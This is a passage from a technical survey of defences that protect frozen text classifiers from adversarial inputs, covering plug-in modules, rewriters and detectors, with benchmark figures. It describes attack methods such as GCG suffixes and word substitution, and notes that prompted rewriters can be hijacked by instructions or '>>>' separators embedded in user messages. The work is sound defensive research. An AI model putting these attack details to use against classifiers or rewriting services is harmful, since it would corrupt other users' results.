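This comparison favours PlugAT. The PGD and FreeLB models were trained only on SST-2. PlugAT's module was also trained on SST-2, but the researchers attached it to a BERT that they had fine-tuned on IMDB. Its higher clean accuracy, 93.8% against 89.9% for PGD, therefore comes largely from that BERT. A fairer comparison would include a model adversarially trained on SST-2 and then fine-tuned normally on IMDB, but the experiment did not have one.

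The result is more useful when compared with the same target classifier without a module, and with a module trained on the target data.

| Target dataset | Module | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | none | 94.2 | 12.2 |
| IMDB | trained on SST-2 | 93.8 | 34.0 |
| IMDB | trained on IMDB | 93.9 | 36.1 |
| SST-2 | none | 92.5 | 4.9 |
| SST-2 | trained on IMDB | 91.4 | 10.3 |
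| SST-2 | trained on SST-2 | 92.6 | 20.8 |

The SST-2 module kept about 91% of the possible gain on IMDB, but the IMDB module kept only about a third on SST-2 and lowered clean accuracy by a point. Both tasks classify the sentiment of film reviews and both classifiers started from the same BERT, so this is close to the easiest case for transfer and does not show that a module for film reviews would protect a spam filter.

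### How LAT-ReFT edits hidden states

He and colleagues' LAT-ReFT leaves the input as it is and corrects hidden states partway through the model. They start from a classifier that they have already fine-tuned on clean text, freeze it, and insert one small operation at one layer. ReFT, short for representation fine-tuning, is the name of the operation. It replaces a token's hidden state h, a vector of length d, with

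Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W are trained matrices with r rows and d columns, and b is a trained vector of length r. The rows of R have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the module can change the hidden state only along these r directions. Rh is the hidden state's current position along them, Wh + b is the target position the module computes, and Rᵀ converts the difference back into a vector of length d.

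Suppose d is 2 and r is 1, with R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.25) and b = 0. The module can then change only the first entry, and it computes the correct value from the second.

- For a clean state h = (1, 4), Wh + b is 1 and Rh is also 1, so the module changes nothing.
- If an attack shifts the state to (6, 4), Wh + b is still 1 but Rh is 6. The module adds 1 − 6 = −5 to the first entry and restores (1, 4).
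- If an attack shifts the second entry instead, to (1, 8), Wh + b becomes 2 and the output is (2, 8). The module can't repair the second entry, and it has now spoiled the first.

A real module has many more directions, but it has the same weakness if the attack moves the state outside them. He and colleagues use r = 64, which means training about 524,000 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have length 4,096. In service, the module adds about 1.6 million operations for each edited token, which is negligible next to the roughly 15 billion the model itself needs per token.

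On Llama, adding directions cut GCG's success rate from 94% of texts with 4 directions to 87% with 16, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. The rate was still falling steeply at 64, the largest number tested, so more directions might well lower it further, and the module would still be very small.

During training, PGD searches for a harmful perturbation to the hidden states at one layer, and the module learns to correct the damage at the same layer or a later one. For Llama, PGD perturbs layer 4 and the module is at layer 8. The training loss is the sum of the losses on the clean and perturbed versions of the text, and including the clean loss discourages changes that would harm ordinary inputs.

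### Why correcting only the last token fails

These classifiers predict the label from the last token's hidden state. Correcting only that state is not enough, because the next layer's attention mixes in information from the earlier tokens, which the attack has also altered.

Suppose an attacker appends ten tokens and the module restores the last one perfectly. In the next layer, the last token gives each of the other nine an attention weight of 0.05, and the attack has shifted what each one contributes by 2 in the same direction. The last token's new vector then shifts by 9 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.9, so the perturbation has leaked back in through the other tokens. He and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this leak. The attack also changes the attention weights, which can offset some of the shift, so the bound is above zero only when the direct leak is larger than that effect.

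The remedy is to apply the same operation to each of the last 20 tokens. A second theorem shows that the error in the next attention output stays small if the module restores every token in this window to nearly its clean state. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a module, so the case for the window depends mainly on experiments.

Those experiments used Pythia-1.4B and IMDB. With the module at layer 12 of 24, GCG succeeded on 61% of texts when the module corrected one token and on 26% when it corrected 20. Clean accuracy did not change. The module worked at both early and middle layers, but GCG succeeded much more often when the module was near the end of the model. He and colleagues suggest that by then the perturbation has spread through too many layers for a small correction to remove it.

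### Searching on a pruned copy

LAT-ReFT reduces the computation needed for the search by running it on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks removed. These blocks follow attention in each layer, process each token separately and hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Training then applies the perturbation to the full model. The developer needs the pruned copy only for training.

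The program removes the neurons with the lowest scores first. To score a neuron, it multiplies the neuron's activation (its output for a given token) by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, takes the absolute value, and sums the results over a small set of clean texts. A neuron with activation 3 and gradient 0.01 scores 0.03, while one with activation 0.5 and gradient 0.4 scores 0.20. The program would remove the first neuron sooner, even though it is more active, because it has less effect on the loss.

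On Pythia, pruning a quarter of the neurons by score cut the computation per training step by about 20%, and GCG's success rate rose from 26% to 33%. When He and colleagues pruned the same share at random, GCG succeeded on 95% of texts, so the module gave almost no protection. Pruning half the neurons by score was nearly as bad, with GCG succeeding on 89%. Apparently, a perturbation that works on a badly damaged copy does little to the real model, so the module trains on attacks that are too easy.

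The best share of neurons to prune varies with the task, so a developer would have to test the pruning level for each new classifier. On EnronSpam, a collection of legitimate and spam emails, pruning a quarter of the neurons lowered the GCG attack's success rate from 0.26 to 0.08. He et al. suggest that pruning removed neurons irrelevant to the task.

### Results for LAT-ReFT

In the main tests, either GCG or a random-token attack appends ten tokens to an IMDB review. The random-token attack replaces all ten with new random tokens up to 500 times, stopping when the label changes. The table gives success rates on 100 texts, with LAT for comparison.

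| Model | Attack | No defence | LAT | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random tokens | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GCG | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | random tokens | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | GCG | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | random tokens | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

LAT-ReFT removes most of the vulnerability to adversarial suffixes, though it is less effective than LAT in every comparison. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% on Llama but fell from 97% to 94% on Pythia.

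On Qwen, random suffixes beat the gradient-guided attack, GCG, by 0.38 to 0.26. He and colleagues think that random suffixes exploit a tendency to turn negative labels into positive ones, which GCG did not expose. An attacker can use whichever method works better, so the relevant figure for Qwen is at least 0.38. The result also suggests that ten rounds of GCG may not find all the weaknesses in a defended model. GCG computed gradients through the module, so it attacked the whole defended system, but He and colleagues note that they have not tried stronger attacks that exploit knowledge of the window or the layer.

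The position of the added tokens also matters. On Pythia, the researchers placed ten GCG tokens at the end of the review, 90% of the way through, or at the start. The defended model in this test seems to be the version trained without pruning, since its result with the tokens at the end matches that version's.

| Position of added tokens | No defence | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| End | 0.97 | 0.26 |
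| 90% of the way through | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Start | 0.26 | 0.24 |

LAT-ReFT made almost no difference to attacks at the start, where the success rates of 0.26 and 0.24 differ by two texts. The undefended model was already much less vulnerable there than at the end, because tokens at the start are far from the state that determines the label. With the module in place, the end is no longer the weakest point, and an attacker who can insert tokens anywhere would do better just before it, with a success rate of 0.34.

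Results on other tasks were mixed. On EnronSpam, LAT-ReFT cut GCG's success rate from 0.96 to 0.08, compared with 0.29 under LAT. On PasswordMatch, the rate was 0.52 under LAT-ReFT, 0.04 under R2D2 and 0.88 under LAT.

On the three IMDB classifiers, LAT-ReFT needed on average 29.6% less computation per step than LAT. The reduction on Llama was only 16%, from 167.0 to 139.8 trillion operations. Memory may matter more to an operator with limited hardware. Peak memory use fell from 25.4 to 11.0 gigabytes on Pythia and from 56.4 to 14.8 on Qwen, so training fits on graphics processors with much less memory.

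These figures do not show whether LAT-ReFT is better than PlugAT, because Zheng and colleagues tested substitutions and misspellings within the text, while He and colleagues tested strings of added tokens. An attacker who swaps synonyms throughout a long review would mostly alter tokens outside LAT-ReFT's window, and its results do not measure how well it would defend against this.

### Tuning a prefix while the service runs

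PlugAT and LAT-ReFT finish training before the service starts. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) instead adjust the defence for each batch of incoming texts. They turn GPT2-medium, a frozen language model with 24 layers, into a classifier by training ten prefix vectors at each layer in the ordinary way. The defence adds a correction to those vectors in three steps.

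1. Run the training texts through the model and record the hidden states at the position where the model produces its label. Keep only the texts that it classifies correctly.
2. At each layer, find the few directions along which these states vary most. A matrix Q projects any state onto them.
3. When a new batch arrives, adjust the correction to reduce the part of the batch's hidden states that lies outside those directions, ‖H(I − Q)‖, where H is the table of the batch's states and I is the identity matrix. Then classify the batch.

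If hidden states had two dimensions and correct states varied only along the first, a state of (3, 4) would have an error of 4. The tuning might move it to (3, 1), reducing the error to 1. The tuning needs no label and no knowledge of the attack. It relies on the assumptions that altered texts push the hidden states away from the region that correct classifications occupy, and that moving the states back restores the right label.

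The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers added the correction. UAT (universal adversarial triggers) puts the same short string before every input. AG's News is a set of news items, and SNLI is a textual entailment task.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | PWWS (%) | TextBugger (%) | UAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.5 → 92.6 | 16.6 → 50.4 | 8.8 → 46.7 | 5.1 → 85.7 |
| AG's News | 86.4 → 86.5 | 43.0 → 53.9 | 43.2 → 51.8 | 52.2 → 76.5 |
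| SNLI | 72.5 → 72.7 | 25.5 → 34.7 | 32.9 → 36.6 | 30.2 → 71.0 |

The gains on SST-2 are much larger than PlugAT's, but the model and most of the attacks differ. The gains also vary by dataset. Against VIPER, which swaps letters for look-alikes, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 44.7% on SST-2 but only from 24.6% to 24.9% on AG's News. All five attacks in the study are older than the defence, so none was designed to defeat the tuning step.

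The disadvantage is that the operator needs gradients in service, not just in training. Yang and Liu describe the tuning time as negligible compared with adversarial training, but the operator must repeat the tuning for every batch, while training happens once. They tune only the three lowest layers, which limits the work per step. Batching also means that one customer's text can affect the correction the system applies to another's. Tuning for each text separately avoids this. In their tests it gave similar results against most attacks, though accuracy under UAT on SST-2 fell from 85.7% to 73.1%.

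Yang and Liu also tried adversarial training on the prefix vectors alone, an approach close to PlugAT's. It raised accuracy under PWWS on SST-2 from 16.6% to 30.6%, which supports Zheng and colleagues' finding that such vectors can learn some robustness. But each pass through the training data took about five times as long as in ordinary training.

Training the prefix on texts that PWWS had altered worked better against PWWS, with 56.6% accuracy after 100 epochs, but accuracy under VIPER fell from 42.1% after 20 epochs to 23.0% after 100. A small module can evidently overfit to one attack, so an operator who trains on altered texts should test it against other attacks before ending training.

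### Adversarially trained adapters and low-rank modules

Many operators already use a frozen general-purpose model with a small trained module for each task. The module may be an adapter (a small network inserted into each layer) or a pair of low-rank matrices, as in LoRA. These operators can make the task module itself more robust.

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, train one adapter on clean texts and another on altered ones. The adversarial adapter alone is unsuitable for ordinary traffic: in tests on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the model trained only on altered texts got 55.7% of clean inputs right, compared with 91.7% for the model trained only on clean ones. Their method, AdpMixup, therefore mixes the two for each input:

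θ = θ₀ + β × (clean adapter) + (1 − β) × (adversarial adapter)

θ₀ stands for the frozen weights. The mixing weight β depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 0.10, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have one of about 0.67. If the clean adapter's prediction is confident, β is close to 1. If it is uncertain, the system treats the text as a possible attack and gives more weight to the adversarial adapter. A similar calculation with the adversarial adapter's prediction supplies a second estimate, and β is the average of the two.

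Averaged over five language tasks and several word-level attacks, AdpMixup raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 49.7% to 71.4%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 91.6%. In this test, the developer knew the attacks in advance and could train on them. A fixed average of the two adapters reached 66.7% under attack and 90.6% on clean text. It achieved most of the gain with one pass through the model, whereas AdpMixup needs a pass with each adapter to measure entropy and another with the mixture.

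The entropy rule also depends on attacks leaving the model uncertain. They often do, because many stop as soon as the label changes. But an attacker who kept going until the clean adapter was confidently wrong would push β back towards 1 and switch off much of the protection.

Adversarial training can improve low-rank modules even when it barely helps full fine-tuning. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) trained several kinds of module on a small part of Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. For each batch, they perturbed the embeddings with a single gradient step and trained on the result. This raised accuracy, averaged over clean text and three kinds of word-level noise, by 19.6 percentage points for LoRA, 9.7 for adapters and 0.9 for full fine-tuning.

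LoRA's gain was largest on clean text, at 23.6 points, which suggests that the perturbations mainly helped it learn from very few examples rather than resist attacks. The noise consisted of replaced, deleted or swapped words, with no attacker searching for the most damaging change. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small module is less likely than a full model to overfit to the perturbed examples. However, the smallest modules tested by He and colleagues could hardly resist GCG at all. A module may therefore be large enough to cope with typing errors but too small to stop a determined attacker.

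Perturbing embeddings also did little for misspellings. On BLESS, a task about how pairs of words relate, deleting a letter cut the accuracy of ordinary LoRA from 89.8% to 60.7%, and training on perturbed embeddings raised this only to 60.8%. A missing letter often moves the embedding much further than the perturbations in training do. Cohen and colleagues then added real one-character edits to training, using the gradient to pick the most harmful ones, which raised accuracy to 65.1%.

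These methods suit an operator whose deployed classifier is already a frozen model with a removable task module. The operator can retrain the module without changing the shared model and keep the old module as a backup, but must validate the classifier again because the module also determines its predictions on ordinary text. If the operator fine-tuned the whole model, there is no separate module to retrain, so PlugAT or LAT-ReFT would fit better.

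## Rewriting the input before the model reads it

A rewriter T replaces an incoming text x′ with a new version, so the system computes f(T(x′)) instead of f(x′), where f is the frozen classifier. The new version need not match the original word for word, as long as the classifier gives it the right label. A rewriter usually processes every text, altered or not, so its mistakes on unaltered text become mistakes of the whole service.

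### Correcting misspellings

The simplest rewriter is a spelling corrector. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a small word-recognition network in front of BERT. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, then uses this and the surrounding words to predict the intended word. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so an attacker gains nothing by swapping inner letters.

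Changing one well-chosen character per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the corrector brought it back to 75%. Accuracy with the corrector was 88.3% against swapped letters, 81.1% against dropped letters and 78.0% against added letters, compared with 69.2%, 63.6% and 50.0% with adversarial training.

When a word is outside the network's vocabulary, the network can leave it unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second network with a larger vocabulary. Using the second network gave the fewest errors, with 6.9 wrong words per 100 compared with 11.2 for an open-source spell checker. However, Pruthi and colleagues found that a more accurate corrector does not always protect the classifier better, because protection also depends on how many different corrected versions an attacker can produce. If 20 misspelled versions of a sentence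 lead to 15 different corrected versions, the attacker has 15 chances to fool the classifier, compared with 4 chances if they lead to only 4, even if some of those corrections are wrong.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) notes that spelling and grammar checkers do not stop word substitution attacks. Defending against these attacks requires a different kind of rewriter.

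### How ATINTER learns to undo an attack

ATINTER, the rewriter from *Don’t Retrain, Just Rewrite*, learns from examples of attacks. The training procedure is as follows:

1. Run TextFooler against the classifier on every text in the training set.
2. Keep every altered version that the attack passes through on the way to its final text.
3. Pair each altered version with the original text, which is the output the rewriter should produce.
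4. Add pairs in which the input and the output are the same unaltered text, so that the rewriter learns to leave clean text alone.
5. Train T5, a language model that turns one text into another, on all the pairs for five epochs.

In the film review from the first section, the attack replaced three words. Suppose it replaced them one at a time and the classifier's probability for "hostile" fell as follows.

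| Input to the rewriter | Probability of "hostile" |
|---|---|
| The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality. | 0.96 |
| The characters, cast in impossibly engineered situations, are totally estranged from reality. | 0.81 |
| The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are totally estranged from reality. | 0.63 |
| The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality. | 0.42 |

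This review gives four training pairs, all with the first sentence as the desired output. The intermediate versions are useful because an attacker has to find the same sequence of substitutions by trial and error. If the rewriter changes "engineered" back to "contrived" at the first step, the probability returns to 0.96 and the attacker cannot see that the substitution would have helped.

Training requires the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Attacking the roughly 67,000 training examples in SST-2 takes 6.4 million queries, at about 95 per text. An operator who runs the classifier can afford this more easily than a customer who pays for each request.

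### Results against five attacks

The table shows results for BERT without and with ATINTER, which used a separate rewriter for each dataset. The attacker could query the system without limit. DeepWordBug is a black-box attack that changes characters. MNLI is a textual entailment task with three labels.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler (%) | TextBugger (%) | PWWS (%) | DeepWordBug (%) | BAE (%) |
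|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 92.0 | 4.8 → 24.0 | 31.3 → 40.5 | 13.4 → 22.9 | 18.6 → 25.3 | 33.9 → 34.2 |
| MR | 84.2 → 84.3 | 10.7 → 21.1 | 37.3 → 45.7 | 18.7 → 26.4 | 22.3 → 32.5 | 38.4 → 38.6 |
| MNLI | 83.5 → 83.0 | 1.1 → 16.1 | 4.2 → 9.7 | 2.4 → 10.9 | 4.2 → 9.5 | 19.3 → 20.4 |
| AG's News | 94.9 → 94.7 | 18.2 → 73.0 | 47.7 → 63.9 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 38.9 → 49.7 | 84.8 → 87.3 |

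The figures under attack are 100 minus the attack success rate, so accuracy under attack may be slightly lower. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On SST-2 under TextFooler, ATINTER did much better than SHIELD, SAFER and Sample Shielding, which all stayed below 9%. SAFER and Sample Shielding combine predictions for randomly changed copies of a text.

Protection was strongest on AG's News, perhaps because a news item contains many words that point to its topic, which help the rewriter work out what an altered word should be. The SST-2 texts, by contrast, average only nine words.

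ATINTER had almost no effect against BAE on the two film-review datasets. The researchers suggest this is because BAE takes its replacements from BERT, whereas ATINTER learned from TextFooler's synonyms. But more training on BAE examples would not supply the information missing from their example of an attack, in which BAE changes "The government made a quick decision" to "The doctor made a quick decision". Nothing in the new sentence indicates that the original was about a government.

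### Moving the rewriter to another classifier or task

A rewriter trained on attacks against one classifier can protect other classifiers that do the same task. The researchers put the SST-2 rewriter, trained on attacks against BERT, in front of three other models and attacked them with TextFooler.

| Classifier | Without ATINTER (%) | With ATINTER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8 | 24.0 |
| RoBERTa | 5.0 | 25.1 |
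| DistilBERT | 2.9 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT | 4.2 | 19.0 |

All three are relatives of BERT, and TextFooler tends to make similar substitutions whichever of them it attacks. The result is still useful to someone who rents a classifier, because they can train the rewriter against a similar model of their own instead of sending millions of queries to the provider.

The SST-2 rewriter transferred much less consistently to other tasks. The next table compares it with a rewriter trained for each task, again under TextFooler attack.

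| Task | No rewriter (%) | SST-2 rewriter (%) | Rewriter for this task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| AG's News | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

On MR, the rewriter trained on SST-2 beat the one trained on MR itself, probably because SST-2 supplied more than six times as many training texts and both datasets contain film reviews. On AG's News, the SST-2 rewriter achieved less than a quarter of the gain from a rewriter trained for that task, and on MNLI about a ninth. An operator with several different tasks should therefore expect to train more than one rewriter, or one on texts from all the tasks. The researchers suggest the second option but did not try it.

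They did try training on general text. They replaced 15% of the words in 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with words that have similar embeddings, then trained T5 to restore the originals. This required no classifier queries, and by itself it raised the SST-2 result under TextFooler from 4.8% to 9.6%. Using it as a first stage before the usual training raised the result from 24.0% to 26.5%.

### How light the rewriter is

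ATINTER leaves the classifier untouched, but its standard version uses a T5 model with 220 million weights, twice as many as the BERT model it protects. The researchers also trained smaller and larger versions for SST-2. In the table, the result for plain BERT is the average of its five results above.

| Rewriter | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Average under five attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 92.4 | 20.4 |
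| T5-small | 60 million | 92.4 | 21.9 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 92.0 | 29.4 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 92.4 | 37.8 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 92.1 | 45.9 |

The only version of the rewriter smaller than BERT added 1.5 points to accuracy under attack, which hardly justifies using it. The largest has 3 billion weights, about 27 times as many as BERT, and added 25.5 points. Accuracy under attack was still rising at that size, so a larger rewriter might do better.

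The rewriter also slows the service. With ATINTER, a prediction took 95 milliseconds on average, compared with 22 for SHIELD. A service that handles a million texts a day one after another would need about 26 hours of processing instead of 6, and therefore a second processor. T5 writes its output one token at a time, so long documents take longer than short messages. The extra time matters less if the deployed model is much larger than the rewriter.

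### Masking words and refilling them

Another way to remove an attacker's words is to delete words at random and let a language model fill the gaps. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a defence that makes ten copies of each text. In each copy, it replaces some words with blanks and inserts a few extra blanks, and BERT fills them in. The defence then averages the classifier's probabilities across the ten copies. For example, if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 on three copies that still contain the harmful word and 0.9 on the other seven, the average is 0.75 and the prediction is correct. The method needs no examples of attacks.

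Li and colleagues write that their method "is not a plug-and-play system", because in its full form a single adversarially trained model both fills the blanks and classifies the text. But they also tested a plug-in version, in which a separate, unmodified BERT fills the blanks and an ordinary fine-tuned classifier classifies the text. The results below are for 100 IMDB reviews.

| System | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler (%) | BERT-Attack (%) |
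|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| With masking and refilling, one copy | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| With masking and refilling, several copies | 94 | 72 | 60 |
| Full system with adversarial training | 93 | 86 | 77 |

Most of the gain therefore requires no retraining, only several refilled copies of each text. A single copy protects little and lowers clean accuracy by seven points, because the refilling sometimes hides a word that mattered. With ten copies, each text takes ten passes to fill the blanks and ten to classify the results.

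These attacks could choose from only 12 replacements per word. When Li and colleagues allowed TextFooler 50, the full system's accuracy on IMDB fell from 81.5% to 51.0%. They did not test the version with a separate classifier against 50 candidates, but it would presumably do worse.

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, developed the idea further and report success against character changes as well as word substitution.

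### General-purpose language models as rewriters

*Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposed prompting a general-purpose language model to rewrite the input, which may make training a rewriter unnecessary. In *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025), Jiang, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, to produce three versions of each text: a paraphrase, a summary, and a translation into another language and back. The frozen classifier labels all three, and the majority label is used. The summary can break ties because it was the most reliable version under attack.

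Some operators cannot send customers' messages to another company. For them, Jiang and colleagues collected GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 sentences and trained three copies of GPT-2, a much smaller model, to imitate them. The table gives results for BERT on SST-2.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | DeepWordBug (%) | PWWS (%) | TextBugger (%) | TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.70 | 15.52 | 12.27 | 27.44 | 4.69 |
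| ATINTER | 90.97 | 26.35 | 24.91 | 41.88 | 24.19 |
| GPT-4o, three versions | 92.06 | 89.53 | 81.95 | 88.81 | 79.06 |
| GPT-2 imitators, three versions | 88.81 | 85.92 | 76.53 | 80.14 | 74.01 |

GPT-4o restored most of the lost accuracy, but this test was much easier than a live attack. Jiang and colleagues first altered the texts to fool BERT alone, then had GPT-4o rewrite them. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts often only just fool the classifier, and almost any rewording may undo the effect. An attacker who can query the whole system would keep searching for a text that still fools the classifier after GPT-4o has rewritten it. The operator would also pay for three GPT-4o outputs each time the attacker tried.

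The comparison with ATINTER may be unfair for the same reason. Its results here are within about two points of those in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, where the attacker queried the defended system. Texts prepared in advance should be easier to repair, so it is unclear whether ATINTER and GPT-4o faced the same test.

The sample was also small, apparently 277 texts, since every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/277. The rise in clean accuracy with GPT-4o amounts to one text. On AG's News, with RoBERTa as the classifier, clean accuracy fell from 94.58% to 92.42% with GPT-4o and to 88.81% with the imitators.

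A model that can restate a film review can also judge whether the review is favourable. Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurately GPT-4o labels the attacked texts by itself, and an operator should measure this before paying for three rewrites per text. If GPT-4o alone is more accurate than the old classifier reading its rewrites, the classifier adds only a familiar output format.

Two other studies used prompted models to protect GPT-3.5 from PromptAttack, in which a language model writes the altered text. The stronger form of the attack first shows the attacking model some examples. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024) describes LLAMOS, which uses GPT-3.5 itself as the rewriter. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a text step by step before rewriting it and then explains its changes.

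| Task and attack | No defence, success rate (%) | LLAMOS (%) | ExplainableGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 56.00 | 23.77 | 40.89 |
| SST-2, with examples | 75.23 | 48.94 | 48.61 |
| RTE, standard | 34.30 | 8.91 | 13.18 |
| RTE, with examples | 36.12 | 9.58 | 10.32 |

Both rewriters helped more on RTE than on SST-2, where the stronger attack still succeeded almost half the time. The newer reasoning model had no clear advantage. The two studies used different prompts, which may matter more than the choice of model. The LLAMOS prompt describes the classification task and tells the rewriter to change an altered sentence so that the classifier labels it correctly, which requires the rewriter to decide what the correct label is.

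LLAMOS also had trouble with an attack that appends up to two stray characters to a sentence, which a person would notice at once. The stronger form of this attack reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 97.66% on clean text to 66.41%. Lin and colleagues improved the defence by describing the unwanted characters in a second prompt, but an operator can do this only after learning what the attack looks like.

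### When rewriting changes the meaning

A rewriter can repair a text only by guessing what the writer meant. Guan and colleagues give two examples in which the label depends on the guess. In one, the rewriter deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a favourable sentence. In the other, it changed "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie" because the rest of the review was mostly positive. Both changes undid an attack, but the same rewriting would reverse the verdict of a customer who really did end a mixed review that way.

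Their evaluation could not detect this kind of harm because it did not cover ordinary texts that needed no repair. They measured the attack success rate, how closely the repaired texts matched the originals when the defence succeeded, and people's opinions of 40 successful repairs.

Negation is especially easy to lose because it often depends on one short word. If an attacker writes "n0t good" and a spelling corrector replaces the unknown word with the neutral "a", the classifier receives "a good". Pruthi and colleagues did not let their attacker edit words of fewer than four letters, so their results do not cover this case. Summarising the input carries a similar risk, since the summary may leave out a "not" or "except" that reverses a sentence.

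Refilling can also change what the text means. In an example from Li and colleagues, a reviewer keeps running out of space on powerboards, but one refilled copy has the reviewer "working out of them on skateboards". The sentiment label stayed the same because it depended on other words. In an entailment task, where the answer may depend on a single noun, such a change could easily cause an error.

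Rewriting the input can make a classifier less accurate when the label depends on the wording itself. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence for Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is guesswork. Paraphrasing lowered it from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered text, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when an attacker had already altered the machine-written texts. This happened because the paraphrases of both human and machine text reflected the style of the paraphrasing model. A spam filter could suffer a milder loss if it relies on odd spelling or phrasing that the rewriting removes.

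Clean accuracy can hide such errors. Suppose a rewriter changes the classifier's labels for 20 texts in 1,000, making 12 correct labels wrong and 8 wrong labels correct. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, the same as for ATINTER on SST-2. An operator can count these changes on ordinary traffic by running the classifier with and without the rewriter, then read the texts whose labels changed.

### Attacks on the rewriter itself

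A rewriter is also a neural network, so an attacker can look for inputs that it rewrites badly. The ATINTER researchers expect such attacks to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's output scores, and because it is hard to make a small change to the input of a model like T5 without causing a larger change in its output. However, they have not explored these attacks, and they advise anyone who adopts ATINTER to check for them.

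Hiding the rewriter's scores offers limited protection, because an attacker can work with the classifier's final scores. In the tests above, TextFooler used only those final scores and still succeeded on about 76% of SST-2 sentences. An attacker could also train a similar rewriter from the public T5 model and search for weaknesses offline, where the operator would not see the queries.

Lin and colleagues tested LLAMOS in a limited contest against another language model. The attacking model changed at most two letters in the repaired text, and LLAMOS then repaired it again. Neither side won completely. The attacking model worked from a general prompt and one example, so a dedicated search might find stronger attacks.

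Prompted rewriters have a further weakness because they receive their instructions and the user's text together. A message can include its own instructions, such as a request to make the text sound favourable. Jiang and colleagues' prompts also put several texts in one request, separated by ">>>", and ask for the new versions in the same order. A user who typed ">>>" in a message could split it into two texts, and other users' messages in the batch might then receive the wrong rewrites. Sending each text in a separate request avoids this but costs more.

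## Detecting altered inputs and deciding what to do with them

A detector estimates whether someone has altered a text but, unlike a rewriter, does not change it. It also differs from a filter for harmful requests, which checks what the user is asking for. The operator can handle flagged texts separately and let the frozen classifier label the rest as before.

A detector scores each text and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of altered texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts it flags. Setting the threshold to flag more texts raises both rates.

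### Replacing rare words with common ones

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. On SST-2, the words that PWWS replaced typically occurred about 120 times in the training data, and their substitutes about 18 times. The detector reverses this tendency:

1. Pick out the words that are rarer in the training data than a set frequency.
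2. For each one, list its synonyms and the words with the most similar embeddings, and substitute the most common of these if it is more common than the original.
3. Run the classifier on both versions of the text.
4. Flag the text if confidence in the first label falls by more than a threshold.

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The classifier went from 99.9% confident that the text was positive to 56.3% confident that it was negative. When the detector restored "smart" and "sweet", confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%, a drop of 56 points and a clear sign of an attack.

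The method needs word counts, two queries to the classifier, and some altered texts for tuning the frequency limit. With a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of clean texts, it detected 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks on IMDB and 65.6% on SST-2.

Detection based on word frequency is weaker when the substitutes are not rare. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested it on IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT. It detected 88.2% of PWWS examples but only 62.1% of those from BAE, which picks words that fit the context. An attacker could also choose substitutes as common as the words they replace, but when Mozes and colleagues imposed that restriction, the attacks had fewer candidate words and became much less effective.

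### Removing one word at a time

An attack that changes only a few words has to make those words matter a great deal. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, look for such words by replacing each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recording the classifier's logits (raw scores). For each word they calculate

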